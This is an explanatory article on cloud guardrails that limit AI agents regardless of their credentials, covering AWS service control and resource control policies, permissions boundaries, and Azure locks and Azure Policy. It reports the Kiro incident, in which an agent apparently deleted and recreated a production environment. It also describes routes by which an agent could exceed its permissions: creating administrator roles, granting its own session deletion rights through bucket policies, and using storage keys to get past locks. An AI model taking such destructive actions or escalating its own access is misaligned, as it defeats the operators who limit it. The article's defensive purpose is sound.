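# Organization-level cloud guardrails that limit AI agents whatever their credentials

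## Why are an AI agent's credentials not a sufficient limit?

In cloud computing, a guardrail is a limit that the cloud platform enforces on requests regardless of the caller's permissions. An organization can apply one to groups of accounts or to a single identity. Guardrails predate AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next step and carry it out through tools such as a command line. Guardrails matter for agents because an agent that writes code and runs operations usually acts with the cloud permissions of the person who started it, or with permissions that someone set aside for it, and these are sometimes broader than anyone intended.

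### Requests, roles and accounts

Every change to a cloud begins as a request. A click in the web console, a typed command and a call from a script all reach Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, as requests of the same form. AWS's *How IAM works* lists what a request contains, including an action such as "delete", the resource to act on, the principal (the human or machine identity making the request), and context such as the sender's network address, the time and any tags on the resource. AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) service checks who the principal is and then decides whether to allow the request.

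The decision depends on policies, which are documents that list permissions and prohibitions. An administrator attaches each policy to an identity or a resource. AWS refuses every request by default, except those from an account's root user (the login that came with the account). Any other principal can do only what a policy allows, and one prohibition in any applicable policy overrides all permissions.

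A role is a set of permissions that a person, program or agent can take on for a time. AWS's *IAM roles* describes it as an identity that isn't tied to one person and that anyone who needs it can assume, receiving temporary credentials instead of a password. An engineer and an agent may use the same role, and AWS policies treat them alike unless someone has added a way to mark the agent's requests.

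On AWS, the basic container for roles, users and resources is an account. The nearest equivalents are a subscription on Microsoft Azure and a project on Google Cloud. Separate accounts isolate resources and keep costs apart, so a company may run many. AWS lets the company join them into an organization, which is a tree with a root at the top, organizational units below it and accounts at the ends of the branches. An organizational unit is a group of accounts and can contain other units. A company might give each product a unit, and divide that unit into production, which serves customers, and pre-production, where engineers experiment. One account, the management account, owns the organization, pays its bills and administers its policies; the others are member accounts. A policy that caps permissions on a unit applies to every member account beneath it, so a central team can limit roles that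 it did not write and may never have seen.

### How an agent comes by its permissions

A coding agent on a developer's own machine uses whatever credentials the developer chooses. An AWS security guide to agents describes a set-up in which the developer edits a configuration file. The file connects the agent to an MCP server, which offers it tools through the Model Context Protocol, and specifies the credentials to use. AWS observes that developers, when nobody stops them, often choose their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role.

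A user can also sign in through a browser to authorize an agent to work through the AWS MCP Server, which Amazon runs. The agent then acts on the user's behalf with the user's existing identity and permissions. AWS says the authorization adds no permissions, but it does not by itself remove any. If the user revokes it, the agent cannot get new access tokens, but existing tokens stay valid for up to an hour. AWS tells administrators who need immediate containment to write a policy that denies requests from the affected session.

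An agent that runs on a company's servers gets its permissions from an execution role, which an engineer assigns to the hosting environment and which applies to everything the agent does there. If the company controls the agent's code, the code can request temporary credentials for each tool with a session policy, an extra policy that can only subtract from the role's permissions. Users of ready-made assistants such as Amazon's Kiro or Anthropic's Claude Code cannot do this because they cannot change how the assistant makes its calls, so all the limits have to be in place before it starts.

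When a developer gives an agent an existing role, the agent gets permissions that were chosen for a person or a conventional application. An administrator's role may include every operation on S3, Amazon's storage service, because the administrator is assumed to know which data matter and when to leave them alone. A conventional application's permissions are based on the assumption that a reviewer can read the code and find every call it will make. Neither assumption holds for an agent, which chooses its calls while it runs and can make thousands of them in seconds.

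Roles created specifically for agents also accumulate permissions. AWS describes developers who add permissions as an agent gains new tools and never remove the old ones, until a role that began as read-only can write and delete across several services. It recommends a quarterly review. AWS gives no figures for how common this drift is, and it sells both agents and the controls it recommends for them, so its guide is better evidence of how drift happens than of how often. The explanation is still plausible, because people quickly fix a missing permission that stops work but can overlook a surplus one that causes no trouble until something uses it.

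An agent can misuse its permissions by mistake or because of an attack. An agent assigned to clear out temporary files may mistake production data for temporary data, and one that analyses storage costs may delete data in daily use because it wrongly concludes that they are idle. An attacker may plant text that steers the agent (prompt injection), for instance to make it overwrite a database table it was meant to read, or may tamper with the software behind an MCP server so that it copies data out with the agent's credentials. In all of these cases the agent's role allows the request, so checking the role does not reveal a problem. AWS therefore advises designers to assume that an agent can use any permission it holds, and to start by deciding how much damage they could accept.

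### The Kiro interruption of December 2025

The best-known example of an AI agent with an over-broad role comes from Amazon, which disputes much of the account. Amazon launched Kiro, its agentic coding tool, in July 2025 and set a goal of having 80 percent of its staff use it weekly, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing AWS system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

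According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Amazon employees told the newspaper of another recent incident involving Amazon Q Developer, a second coding assistant. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

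Amazon replied publicly the next day, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions (geographic groups of data centres). Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer enquired about the interruption. GeekWire placed the region in mainland China. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests authorization before it acts.

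Accounts of the second incident contradict each other. In a statement, Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The account of the deletion comes from the Financial Times' anonymous sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied it. Amazon called the event brief but gave no duration to compare with the 13 hours, and the press reports mention only an internal post-mortem. Outsiders therefore cannot determine which requests Kiro sent or whether a particular guardrail would have blocked them.

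Neither side disputes that the role permitted more than it should have. They disagree about whether to blame the agent for using the permissions or the people who left them there. Amazon makes a fair point that any tool could have caused the same interruption. The company also said that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, which a single incident cannot test. But if Amazon is right, the case for a limit above the role gets stronger, since a tired engineer or a faulty script could have done the same thing. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI.

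Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" afterwards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also reported staff training. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. Peer review requires a second person to approve access, but it doesn't reduce the role's permissions once that person has agreed. Some of the safeguards Amazon did not name may reduce them.

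The question came up again in March 2026, after further outages at Amazon. According to press accounts collected by Fortune (2026), internal documents for a meeting about the outages initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also told Fortune (2026) that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon's explanation is again about how far an error could spread, whether a person or an AI made it.

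### Instructions, roles and guardrails

An operator can tell an agent in the prompt to stay away from production, but that instruction works only as far as the agent follows it. AWS doesn't receive the instruction, and a request to delete a database looks the same whether or not the prompt forbade it. When Kiro asks the user for authorization, that also happens on the agent's side of the connection.

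A role defines what its holder may do, and the cloud platform enforces it. If the role lacks permission to delete a database, the deletion fails however the agent is prompted. But as in the Kiro case, a role is only as narrow as its author made it, and the developer may pick a different one.

A guardrail limits what any role can do. Someone with authority over the organization or the account sets it, and a request succeeds only if both the role and the guardrail allow it. Suppose a guardrail forbids deleting production databases, but an engineer's administrator role permits it. The deletion fails whether the engineer, an agent in the engineer's session, or a thief with the engineer's password attempts it. The guardrail grants no permissions, so each of them still needs a role to do anything.

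AWS recommends narrow roles as the first step, but with a ready-made assistant the developer chooses the role and may not choose a narrow one. AWS recommends permissions boundaries and service control policies for such assistants because they apply whichever role the developer selects. These guardrails cannot replace narrow roles, since a limit that covers many teams has to allow all their legitimate work and will usually permit far more than one agent needs.

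The guardrail that matters for an agent's cloud access is a limit in the cloud platform, which AWS calls a "permissions guardrail". In AI, the word often refers instead to software that screens a model's inputs and outputs, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, was talking about safeguards for AI tools, not limits in the cloud platform, when he told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

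Platform guardrails take four main forms:

- A service control policy is an AWS organization policy that caps what principals in member accounts can do.
- A permissions boundary is a policy on one AWS user or role that sets the most its identity-based policies can grant.
- A resource lock is an Azure setting that blocks deletion or change of a resource for all users until someone removes the lock.
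- An admission controller is a check in Kubernetes, the widely used open-source system for running software in containers, that can refuse a write request even after the system has authorized the caller.

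## How do service control policies and permissions boundaries cap an over-broad role on AWS?

An administrator role on AWS permits every action, but requests made with it must also pass checks separate from the role's own policies, including service control policies (SCPs) and permissions boundaries.

### How AWS decides on a request

AWS calls its default refusal, when no policy allows a request, an implicit deny. A refusal because a statement with the effect "Deny" matches the request is an explicit deny. For a request within one account, AWS (2025) gives this order of checks:

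1. AWS searches all the policies that apply to the request, of every type, for an explicit deny. If it finds one, it refuses the request and stops.
2. It looks for an allow in the resource control policies (RCPs), organization policies that cap what anyone can do to resources in member accounts. There is always one to find, because AWS attaches an RCP that allows everything and that nobody can detach.
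3. It looks for an allow in the SCPs that cover the principal's account. If there is none, it refuses the request.
4. It reads any resource-based policy, which is a policy on the resource itself that names who may use it, such as the bucket policy on an S3 storage bucket. An allow here can be enough to grant access, and for some principals it settles the matter at once.
5. It looks for an allow in the identity-based policies, which are the ones on the user or role. Without one, and without a sufficient grant from the resource, it refuses the request.
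6. If the user or role has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow the action too.
7. If the code that obtained the temporary credentials passed a session policy, that policy must also allow the action.

Leaving resource-based policies aside, the result is an intersection of sets:

effective permissions = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ P ∩ R) − D

Here, I is the set of requests that the identity-based policies allow. B, S, P and R are the sets that the boundary, the session policy, the SCPs and the RCPs allow, and D contains every request that any policy explicitly denies. If a role has no boundary, B contains every request, and if it has no session policy, S does. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the same intersections, and adds that for a resource-based policy in the same account, AWS takes the union of what the identity-based and resource-based policies grant.

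AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made policy for administrators, allows every action on every resource. For a role with this policy, I contains everything, so the outcome depends on the other terms, and giving the role more permissions cannot change it.

### What an account inherits from the levels above it

An administrator can attach an SCP to the organization's root, an organizational unit or a single account. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an action is available in an account only if an SCP allows it at every level from the root to the account, including the account itself. A deny at any level blocks the action.

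Suppose an account belongs to a unit called Production, which sits directly under the root. If the root and the account each have an SCP that allows S3, but Production has no such policy, nobody in the account can use S3. When an organization first turns SCPs on, AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess, which allows everything, to the root and every unit and account so that accounts keep working. An administrator who removes it from the root without replacing it cuts off every member account from every AWS service.

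When one level has several SCPs, the actions they allow are combined. AWS gives the example of a root with two policies, one allowing IAM and EC2 (Amazon's virtual servers) and the other allowing S3 and CloudWatch (its monitoring service). Accounts under that root can use only those four services, even though FullAWSAccess is still attached to their units. The set P in the formula is therefore P(root) ∩ P(unit) ∩ P(account), with one term for each level on the path. Each term is the union of the allows attached at that level.

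SCPs combine by union within a level and by intersection between levels, which is easy to get wrong. An administrator who wants a unit to use only EC2 might attach an SCP that allows EC2 and leave FullAWSAccess beside it. The new SCP then has no effect, because FullAWSAccess still allows everything at that level. An administrator can also block too much. If a unit's only SCP allows S3 and another SCP at the root denies S3, accounts in the unit cannot use any service.

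In *SCP Evaluation*, a question on AWS's re:Post forum, a user quoted a table from AWS's documentation in which the root allowed everything, an organizational unit allowed EC2, and the accounts below were listed as having full access. The user thought the table was wrong because the unit's policy should have limited the accounts. In AWS's current documentation, accounts in a similar arrangement get only EC2, as the user expected.

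An organization can use an allow list, which replaces FullAWSAccess with the services it wants to permit, or a deny list, which keeps FullAWSAccess and adds prohibitions. An allow list blocks new AWS services until an administrator adds them. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* still recommends one broad allow and several targeted denies in most cases, because each deny works independently, while overlapping allows can restore access that someone meant to block. But a deny list stops only the actions its author thought of, which matters more with an agent because it may try a service that no engineer on the team has ever used.

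### What an SCP can express

Until September 2025, SCPs had a narrower policy language than IAM policies. An allow statement in an SCP could list actions but could not limit them to particular resources or conditions. AWS (2025) announced on 19 September that SCPs now accept conditions, individual resources and the NotAction element (all actions except those listed) in allow statements. They also accept the NotResource element (all resources except those listed) and wildcards at the beginning or in the middle of an action's name.

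Before the change, deny statements could already use conditions and name individual resources, so an organization could forbid deleting a particular database or launching any server larger than a chosen type. The main gain for deny statements is NotResource. AWS illustrates it with Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Previously, an SCP had to deny each unwanted vendor's models by name, and administrators had to update it whenever another vendor appeared. With NotResource, one statement denies every model except Amazon's own, so it also covers other vendors' future models.

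SCPs support the full policy language in AWS's commercial and GovCloud regions, except that they still have no Principal or NotPrincipal element, according to AWS's *SCP syntax*. A statement therefore applies to every principal in the affected accounts unless a condition narrows it. The same document still contains a sentence requiring allow statements to cover all resources, which contradicts its table of supported elements. The edition for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate AWS cloud, lists the old restrictions. The announcement did not cover that cloud, so administrators there should test a policy before relying on the new elements.

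AWS warns against some of the new options because an allow statement that uses a wildcard, or that allows everything except a list of actions, also permits any matching action AWS adds later. The same behavior makes a broad deny safer, since it automatically covers new actions.

In May, AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs that an administrator can attach to each root, organizational unit or account from 5 to 10, and the maximum length of each SCP from 5,120 to 10,240 characters. Administrators can now attach four times as much policy text at each level, which leaves more room for deny lists that name actions one by one.

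### An administrator's role in a production account

Consider an agent that maintains a company's servers and databases. A developer has given it a role with AdministratorAccess in a production account. The account belongs to the Production unit, and FullAWSAccess remains attached at the root, the unit and the account. The central team has attached a second SCP to the unit, with this statement:

```json
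{
  "Sid": "DenyDatabaseDeletion",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "rds:DeleteDBCluster"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

RDS is Amazon's managed relational database service. One of the two actions deletes a database server, and the other deletes a cluster of them. The asterisk makes the statement apply to every database in the unit's accounts.

Before an upgrade, the agent requests a snapshot, a stored copy of the database, with the action `rds:CreateDBSnapshot`. AWS finds no matching deny, because the SCP denies only deletions and no RCP blocks the request. FullAWSAccess supplies the allow that the SCP check requires at all three levels. The database has no resource-based policy, so AWS checks the role, where AdministratorAccess allows the action. The role has no permissions boundary and the session has no session policy, so AWS creates the snapshot.

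Later the agent wrongly concludes that the database is left over from a test and sends `rds:DeleteDBInstance`. AWS checks for denies first, finds the deny, and refuses the request without evaluating AdministratorAccess.

An agent looking for another way to finish its task could try to give itself more permissions. Attaching another administrator policy to its role would achieve nothing, because the role already allows everything. Creating a new administrator role or user would not help either, because the SCP covers every user and role in the account, including the root user. If the agent assumed a role in an account outside the Production unit, this SCP would no longer cover its requests, but deleting the database from there would also require a cross-account grant.

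AWS recommends giving each statement a descriptive identifier, such as the one above, instead of a generic "Statement1", so that engineers can find the SCP that blocked a legitimate request.

The deny statement protects the database only as a cloud resource. If the agent has the database's password, it can still empty every table with SQL commands, which go to the database server without passing through AWS's policy checks. Deciding which cloud actions to deny is therefore a separate task from writing the statement, and a harder one.

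AWS itself uses SCPs to block actions in accounts without changing their roles. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new service, so far open to a limited number of customers, that lets a customer set a spending limit for a project. As the project approaches the limit, AWS applies SCPs that prevent every user in the project, whatever their roles permit, from calling AI models on Bedrock or creating servers and databases, among other actions.

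### Requests that SCPs do not restrict

SCPs have no effect on users or roles in the management account, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. If the agent in the example had the same role in that account, and the database were also there, the agent's request to delete the database would succeed. SCPs still apply to delegated administrators, which are member accounts that the organization has designated to run certain functions on its behalf.

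SCPs also exempt service-linked roles, which AWS services use to call other AWS services for the customer. Each role comes with the permissions its service needs. An SCP still applies to the agent's request to a service, but not to the requests the service then makes under its service-linked role. To prevent those requests, the central team has to deny the agent's request that triggers them.

The third gap is that an account's SCPs limit only the principals that belong to that account. If a bucket policy in the production account grants access to a storage bucket to a contractor's account outside the organization, the production account's SCPs do not apply to the contractor's agent.

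An RCP can close this gap. It applies to a resource in a member account no matter who makes the request, including root users and outsiders. The RCP that allows everything stays attached at all levels, so administrators write only deny statements. AWS's *RCP evaluation* says they can place these at any level from the organization's root to the account. A company could attach one RCP at the root to keep all outside identities out of its storage buckets, even if the administrator of one account writes a bucket policy that grants them access.

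RCPs work only for some services. They covered five at launch in November 2024, including S3, and 44 in August 2026, according to *AWS RCP Support by Service* by Native, a cloud security software vendor. AWS added DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in February 2026 (AWS, 2026). AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* does not list RDS, so an RCP could not have protected the database in the example. RCPs also do not apply to service-linked roles, resources in the management account, or encryption keys that AWS manages for customers.

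SCPs also exempt some minor actions that are unlikely to matter to an operations agent, such as signing up for enterprise support as the root user, configuring a domain-name setting for email servers, and performing tasks on a few related services like Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

### Permissions boundaries and agents that create roles

A permissions boundary is an ordinary managed policy that an administrator uses to limit permissions instead of granting them. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary allows S3, CloudWatch and EC2 and whose only permission policy allows her to create users. The two policies allow no actions in common, so she cannot create a user, which the boundary leaves out, or use S3, which her permission policy does not grant.

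The purpose of a permissions boundary is clearer when a principal can create other principals, and less obvious for a role whose policies somebody can simply rewrite. An agent that deploys software often needs to create roles, since a new application needs one to run under. If the agent can attach any policy to those roles, the limits on its own role mean little. It can create a role with AdministratorAccess, assume it, and do whatever its original role prohibited. An attacker who steers the agent with planted text can do the same.

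AWS's solution is to allow the creation of a new identity only if the request sets a particular boundary on it. The relevant context key, `iam:PermissionsBoundary`, holds the name of the boundary in question. AWS's worked example concerns users; adapted to roles, the statement looks like this:

```json
{
  "Sid": "CreateRolesOnlyWithBoundary",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "iam:CreateRole",
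    "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
    }
  }
}
```

The long string is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which AWS uses to identify a resource, in this case a policy called AgentBoundary in one account. A request to create a role matches the statement only if it sets AgentBoundary as the new role's boundary. The next two actions add permissions to existing roles, and the condition limits them to roles that already have AgentBoundary as their boundary. Without that limit, the agent could add permissions to an older role that has no boundary. The last action sets a boundary on an existing role, and the condition requires that boundary to be AgentBoundary.

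Adding the statement to the policies of a role with AdministratorAccess changes nothing, because AdministratorAccess already allows role creation without any condition. AWS's example instead puts the statement in the delegate's own boundary. An administrator, María, wants her colleague Zhang to create users for her. Zhang's permission policy allows every IAM action, but his boundary allows him to create a user only if the condition is met. Both must allow an action, so he can't create users without meeting the condition.

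In AWS's example, Zhang then tries to create a user called Nikhil with full IAM access and read-only access to S3, but forgets the boundary, and AWS refuses the request. When he tries again with the required boundary, the request succeeds. Nikhil can read from S3 and change his own password, but he cannot create users or edit his own policies, even though one of his policies allows every IAM action.

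María's arrangement also includes two explicit denies that stop Zhang from removing boundaries and from editing the policies that serve as boundaries. An agent would need the same restrictions, or it could create a role with AgentBoundary attached and then rewrite AgentBoundary to allow everything.

The new identity can still be stronger than its creator. Zhang cannot use S3, but he can create users who can, so María is in effect trusting him with access to S3, as AWS points out. A new role's own boundary limits it, whatever permissions its creator has. An administrator who wants the roles an agent creates to be no stronger than the agent can use AgentBoundary for both. Any role the agent creates, and any role created by that role, then has the same limit on its permissions.

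A boundary also applies only to the role it is attached to. If the agent can assume an older role that has no boundary, it gets all that role's permissions, so AgentBoundary should deny it permission to assume such roles. Similarly, when a developer chooses the role for a ready-made coding assistant, boundaries limit the assistant only if every role the developer can choose has one.

AWS uses this pattern in its temporary delegated access feature, according to its *Understanding permissions*. A party that wants to create lasting roles during a temporary session submits boundary policies to AWS in advance. Once AWS approves a boundary, nobody can edit it, and it caps every role the party creates or manages through its temporary access.

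### Grants that bypass a boundary

Nikhil's boundary does not mention AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords and similar secrets, but he can still read a secret if its owner adds a resource-based policy that names him. According to AWS, an implicit deny in a boundary does not limit this kind of grant. An explicit deny does limit it, so no bucket policy can give Nikhil access to the bucket of logs that his boundary explicitly denies.

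A resource-based policy that names a role session can grant access without an allow from the role's permissions boundary. Two AWS employees, Matt Luttrell and Dan Peebles, explained why at a company security conference in 2022, and *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (Dahan, 2022) summarized their account. AWS evaluates a request made with a role as if it came from a chain of principals: the account, the role, an internal principal that stands for the boundary, and the session, which is the temporary use of the role that sends the request. A resource-based policy can name a principal at several points in this chain, and AWS then requires an allow only from the SCPs and the policies that come after that point. The boundary comes before the session, so AWS doesn't require its allow when the policy names the session.

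| Principal named in the resource-based policy (same account) | Policies that must also contain an allow |
|---|---|
| The account | SCPs, identity-based policy, boundary, session policy |
| A role | SCPs, boundary, session policy |
| One session of a role | SCPs |
| An IAM user | SCPs |
| Everyone, with a condition that the caller's role has a given ARN | SCPs |

The boundary and session policy apply only if they are set. The last row is the most likely to cause mistakes, because two bucket policies can appear equivalent but have different effects. The boundary stays in force when a bucket policy names a role directly, but not when the policy names everyone and then uses a condition to narrow the grant to the same role.

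There are two exceptions. Using an encryption key or assuming a role always requires an explicit allow in the policy attached to that key or role. When the principal and the resource belong to different accounts, every check on both sides must succeed, whichever principal the resource's policy names.

The rule can let an agent bypass a badly written boundary. Suppose the boundary allows the agent to edit bucket policies but omits permission to delete stored files. The agent could write a bucket policy that grants deletion to its own session, and AWS would then allow it to delete the files, because nothing in the boundary explicitly denies deletion and a typical organization's SCPs allow everything they do not deny. An administrator can prevent this by adding explicit denies for important prohibitions to the boundary, or by withholding permission to edit resource-based policies.

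AWS checks SCPs before it reads any resource-based policy, and it refuses a request that the SCPs don't allow. An allow list in an SCP therefore holds even when a resource-based policy grants access to a session.

### Choosing between the two

| | Service control policy | Permissions boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches to | The root, an organizational unit or an account | One IAM user or role |
| Usually set by | A central team, through the management account | An administrator of the account |
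| Limits | Every user and role in the member accounts below it, including root users | Only the user or role that has it |
| If it contains no allow for an action | AWS refuses the request | AWS refuses the request, unless a resource-based policy grants access directly to the user or session |
| Does not limit | The management account, service-linked roles, outside principals | Any other role that the agent can take on |

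An SCP suits a rule that nobody in a production account should break, such as a ban on deleting databases. A permissions boundary can be as narrow as one agent's task. It also works in the management account, where SCPs don't apply, although a company has little reason to run an agent there.

A permissions boundary is also easier to remove from inside the account than an SCP. A role with AdministratorAccess can remove a boundary unless an explicit deny prevents it, and the administrator who sets up the boundary may forget to include one. An SCP can supply the missing deny. In the limited-release service with spending limits, AWS uses an SCP that stops users from changing a protected group of roles, including by replacing or deleting the roles' boundaries. Only one management role is exempt. An administrator inside such an account therefore can't remove those boundaries or edit the SCP that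 protects them.

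## How do resource locks and organization policies work on Azure and Google Cloud?

On AWS, a central team can stop an administrator's role from deleting a database by attaching a service control policy with an explicit deny. Azure's role system does not let customers write such a deny directly, so they use resource locks or a separate service called Azure Policy. Google Cloud lets customers write denies and also offers several other limits.

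Azure arranges resources in four levels. Management groups contain subscriptions, which contain resource groups, which contain resources such as servers and databases. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, an administrator grants access by assigning a role to a principal at one of these levels, and a principal's permissions are the sum of all its roles. The broadest standard role, Owner, includes the power to assign roles to others.

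Because a principal gets the combined permissions of all its roles, one role cannot limit another. A role can list exceptions to what it grants, but Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization* (2024), a practitioner's blog post, explains that an exception only subtracts from the role that contains it. If a second role grants the excluded action, the principal can still perform it.

### Resource locks

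An administrator can place a lock on a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two levels:

- CanNotDelete lets authorized users read and change a resource but not delete it.
- ReadOnly lets them read it but not change or delete it, much as if everyone had only the Reader role.

Everything below the locked level inherits the lock, including resources added later. If several locks cover a resource, the most restrictive one takes effect. Administrators cannot lock a management group, so a company with 40 subscriptions needs 40 locks to cover them all.

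A lock applies to every user and role. According to Microsoft's *Use resource locks to protect resources*, even an Owner has to remove a lock before doing what it blocks. This extra step gives people a chance to notice a mistake, but an Owner can take it without asking anyone. Removing a lock requires access to the `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/*` actions or the wider set `Microsoft.Authorization/*`. The Owner and User Access Administrator roles have this access, as do some specialized roles, and a customer can add it to a custom role.

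Automated systems often have permission to remove locks too. Journey of the Geek notes that organizations commonly give the Owner role to a deployment pipeline, the software that builds and releases their code, because the pipeline has to assign roles to the services it deploys. Anyone who can change what the pipeline runs, or an agent working through it, could then add a command that removes a lock. A lock firmly limits an agent whose role lacks this permission, but an agent with the Owner role can remove the lock with one extra request.

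Locks that belong to a managed application are harder to remove. Azure Databricks, a data analysis service, keeps its infrastructure in a locked resource group, and users who try to delete the lock get an error because a system application owns it. They can still delete the whole service, which also removes the infrastructure. No lock prevents someone from cancelling a subscription, after which Azure deactivates the resources and, following a waiting period, permanently deletes them.

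### Side effects of locks

A ReadOnly lock blocks more than its name suggests. Azure handles some operations as POST requests, a type of web request that sends data to a server, and the lock blocks these even when they would leave the resource's settings alone. Microsoft lists these consequences, among others:

- Nobody can start or restart a virtual machine in a locked resource group.
- Automation scripts in a locked group do not start.
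- Engineers cannot add capacity to a web application if its hosting plan is in a locked group.
- Users cannot list the access keys of a locked storage account or assign roles on it.
- Operators cannot check the health of the servers behind a locked application gateway, which distributes web traffic.

A ReadOnly lock would prevent an operations agent from restarting a failed server. If engineers respond by giving the agent permission to remove locks, it can also remove the ones that matter. Journey of the Geek recommends ReadOnly locks for infrastructure that rarely changes once it is running, such as ExpressRoute circuits, which are private connections between a company's network and Azure.

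CanNotDelete locks cause fewer problems, most of which arise because the locks prevent routine clean-up. Azure normally deletes old entries from a resource group's deployment history, but it cannot do so under a lock, and new deployments fail once the history reaches 800 entries. Backups fail if someone locks the resource group that holds the Azure backup service's restore points, because the service supports at most 18 restore points and cannot delete old ones under a lock. Locks also stop machine learning clusters from removing unused servers, so the customer keeps paying for them.

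A CanNotDelete lock also prevents anyone from deleting role assignments on the locked resource or group, so an administrator has to remove the lock before revoking an agent's role there.

### Control plane and data plane

Locks apply only to control plane requests, which create, change or delete cloud resources. Requests that read or write the data stored in those resources belong to the data plane. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, Azure control plane requests go to `management.azure.com`, where a service called Azure Resource Manager checks them and applies locks. Data plane requests go straight to the resource, for instance to a storage account's own web address, so Azure Resource Manager can't apply locks to them.

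A lock on a database server prevents anyone from deleting the server, but a user or agent that can log in to the database can still delete every row. This is true even of a ReadOnly lock on a SQL server, which blocks changes to the server's settings but not to its data.

Some operations exist on both planes. For example, Azure Storage has two operations that delete a file share, which is a set of folders that several computers can use. A lock on the storage account blocks the control plane operation, File Shares - Delete, but an agent can still delete the share with the data plane operation, Delete Share. Which operation the agent sends may depend only on the tool it uses.

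Access keys provide another route from the control plane to the data. A storage account's keys give complete access to its contents, and listing them is a control plane operation. A ReadOnly lock blocks this operation, so an agent without the keys is limited to the data permissions of its own identity. A CanNotDelete lock does not block it, so an agent with the Owner role could list the keys and use them to delete all the files in the account, even though the lock prevents it from deleting the account.

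The gap differs between clouds. On AWS, deleting a file from S3 is an IAM action, so a service control policy can forbid it. Microsoft says customers can use an Azure Policy feature, still in preview, to govern some data plane operations.

### Azure Policy at a management group

Azure Policy compares resources and requests with rules that an administrator has written. Each rule, called a policy definition, contains a condition and the effect that follows when the condition is met. An administrator assigns the definition to a management group, a subscription or a resource group, and it covers everything below that level. Some effects can refuse a request. For most resource types, Azure applies these effects before it passes the request to the service that would carry it out.

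Azure Policy's deny effect blocks requests based on the properties a resource would have. For example, it can block a request to create a storage account that is open to the public internet, or an update that would open an existing one. Microsoft says Azure Policy checks the state of resources regardless of who made a change or who has permission to make it, so it blocks an Owner's request just as it would anyone else's. The deny effect does not stop deletions, because a deletion leaves no resource whose properties Azure could check.

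Azure Policy's denyAction effect fills that gap. *Prevent accidental deletions at scale using Azure Policy* (kenieva, 2022), a Microsoft blog post, announced a preview of the effect and said that it could later cover actions other than deletion. The effect became generally available in September 2023 (akanksha_agrawal, 2023, *Generally available*). Microsoft's documentation still lists deletion as the only supported action.

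The rule below protects production accounts in Azure Cosmos DB, one of Microsoft's database services:

```json
{
  "if": {
    "allOf": [
      { "field": "type",
        "equals": "Microsoft.DocumentDB/databaseAccounts" },
      { "field": "tags.environment", "equals": "prod" }
    ]
  },
  "then": {
    "effect": "denyAction",
    "details": {
      "actionNames": [ "delete" ],
      "cascadeBehaviors": { "resourceGroup": "deny" }
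    }
  }
}
```

The condition matches every database account with the tag `environment` set to `prod`. If an administrator assigns the policy to a management group, it covers matching accounts in all the subscriptions below, including accounts created later. An Owner of one subscription cannot remove the assignment, because that role gives no authority over the management group. This is the main advantage over a lock, and it is why Journey of the Geek recommends denyAction for preventing deletions. To prevent changes, the post suggests the deny effect when the organization knows how the resource should be configured, and a ReadOnly lock otherwise.

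The effect has several gaps. The first involves the `cascadeBehaviors` setting, which determines what happens when someone deletes the whole resource group instead of the database account. Microsoft says the default is `deny`, but also says that a policy blocks the deletion of a group only if its rule includes this value, so it is safer to set it explicitly. The setting works only for policies in "indexed" mode, which covers resource types that support tags and locations.

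Deleting a parent resource can remove a protected child. In Microsoft's example, a policy protects the diagnostic settings of a storage account, which control where its logs go. Azure refuses a request to delete the settings, but a request to delete the storage account succeeds and removes the settings with it. To prevent this, an administrator has to protect the parent as well.

Azure exempts some resource types from denyAction so that customers cannot lock themselves out. The exempt types include policy assignments and locks, so an organization cannot use denyAction to stop an Owner from removing a lock. The effect also does not protect resources when someone deletes the whole subscription.

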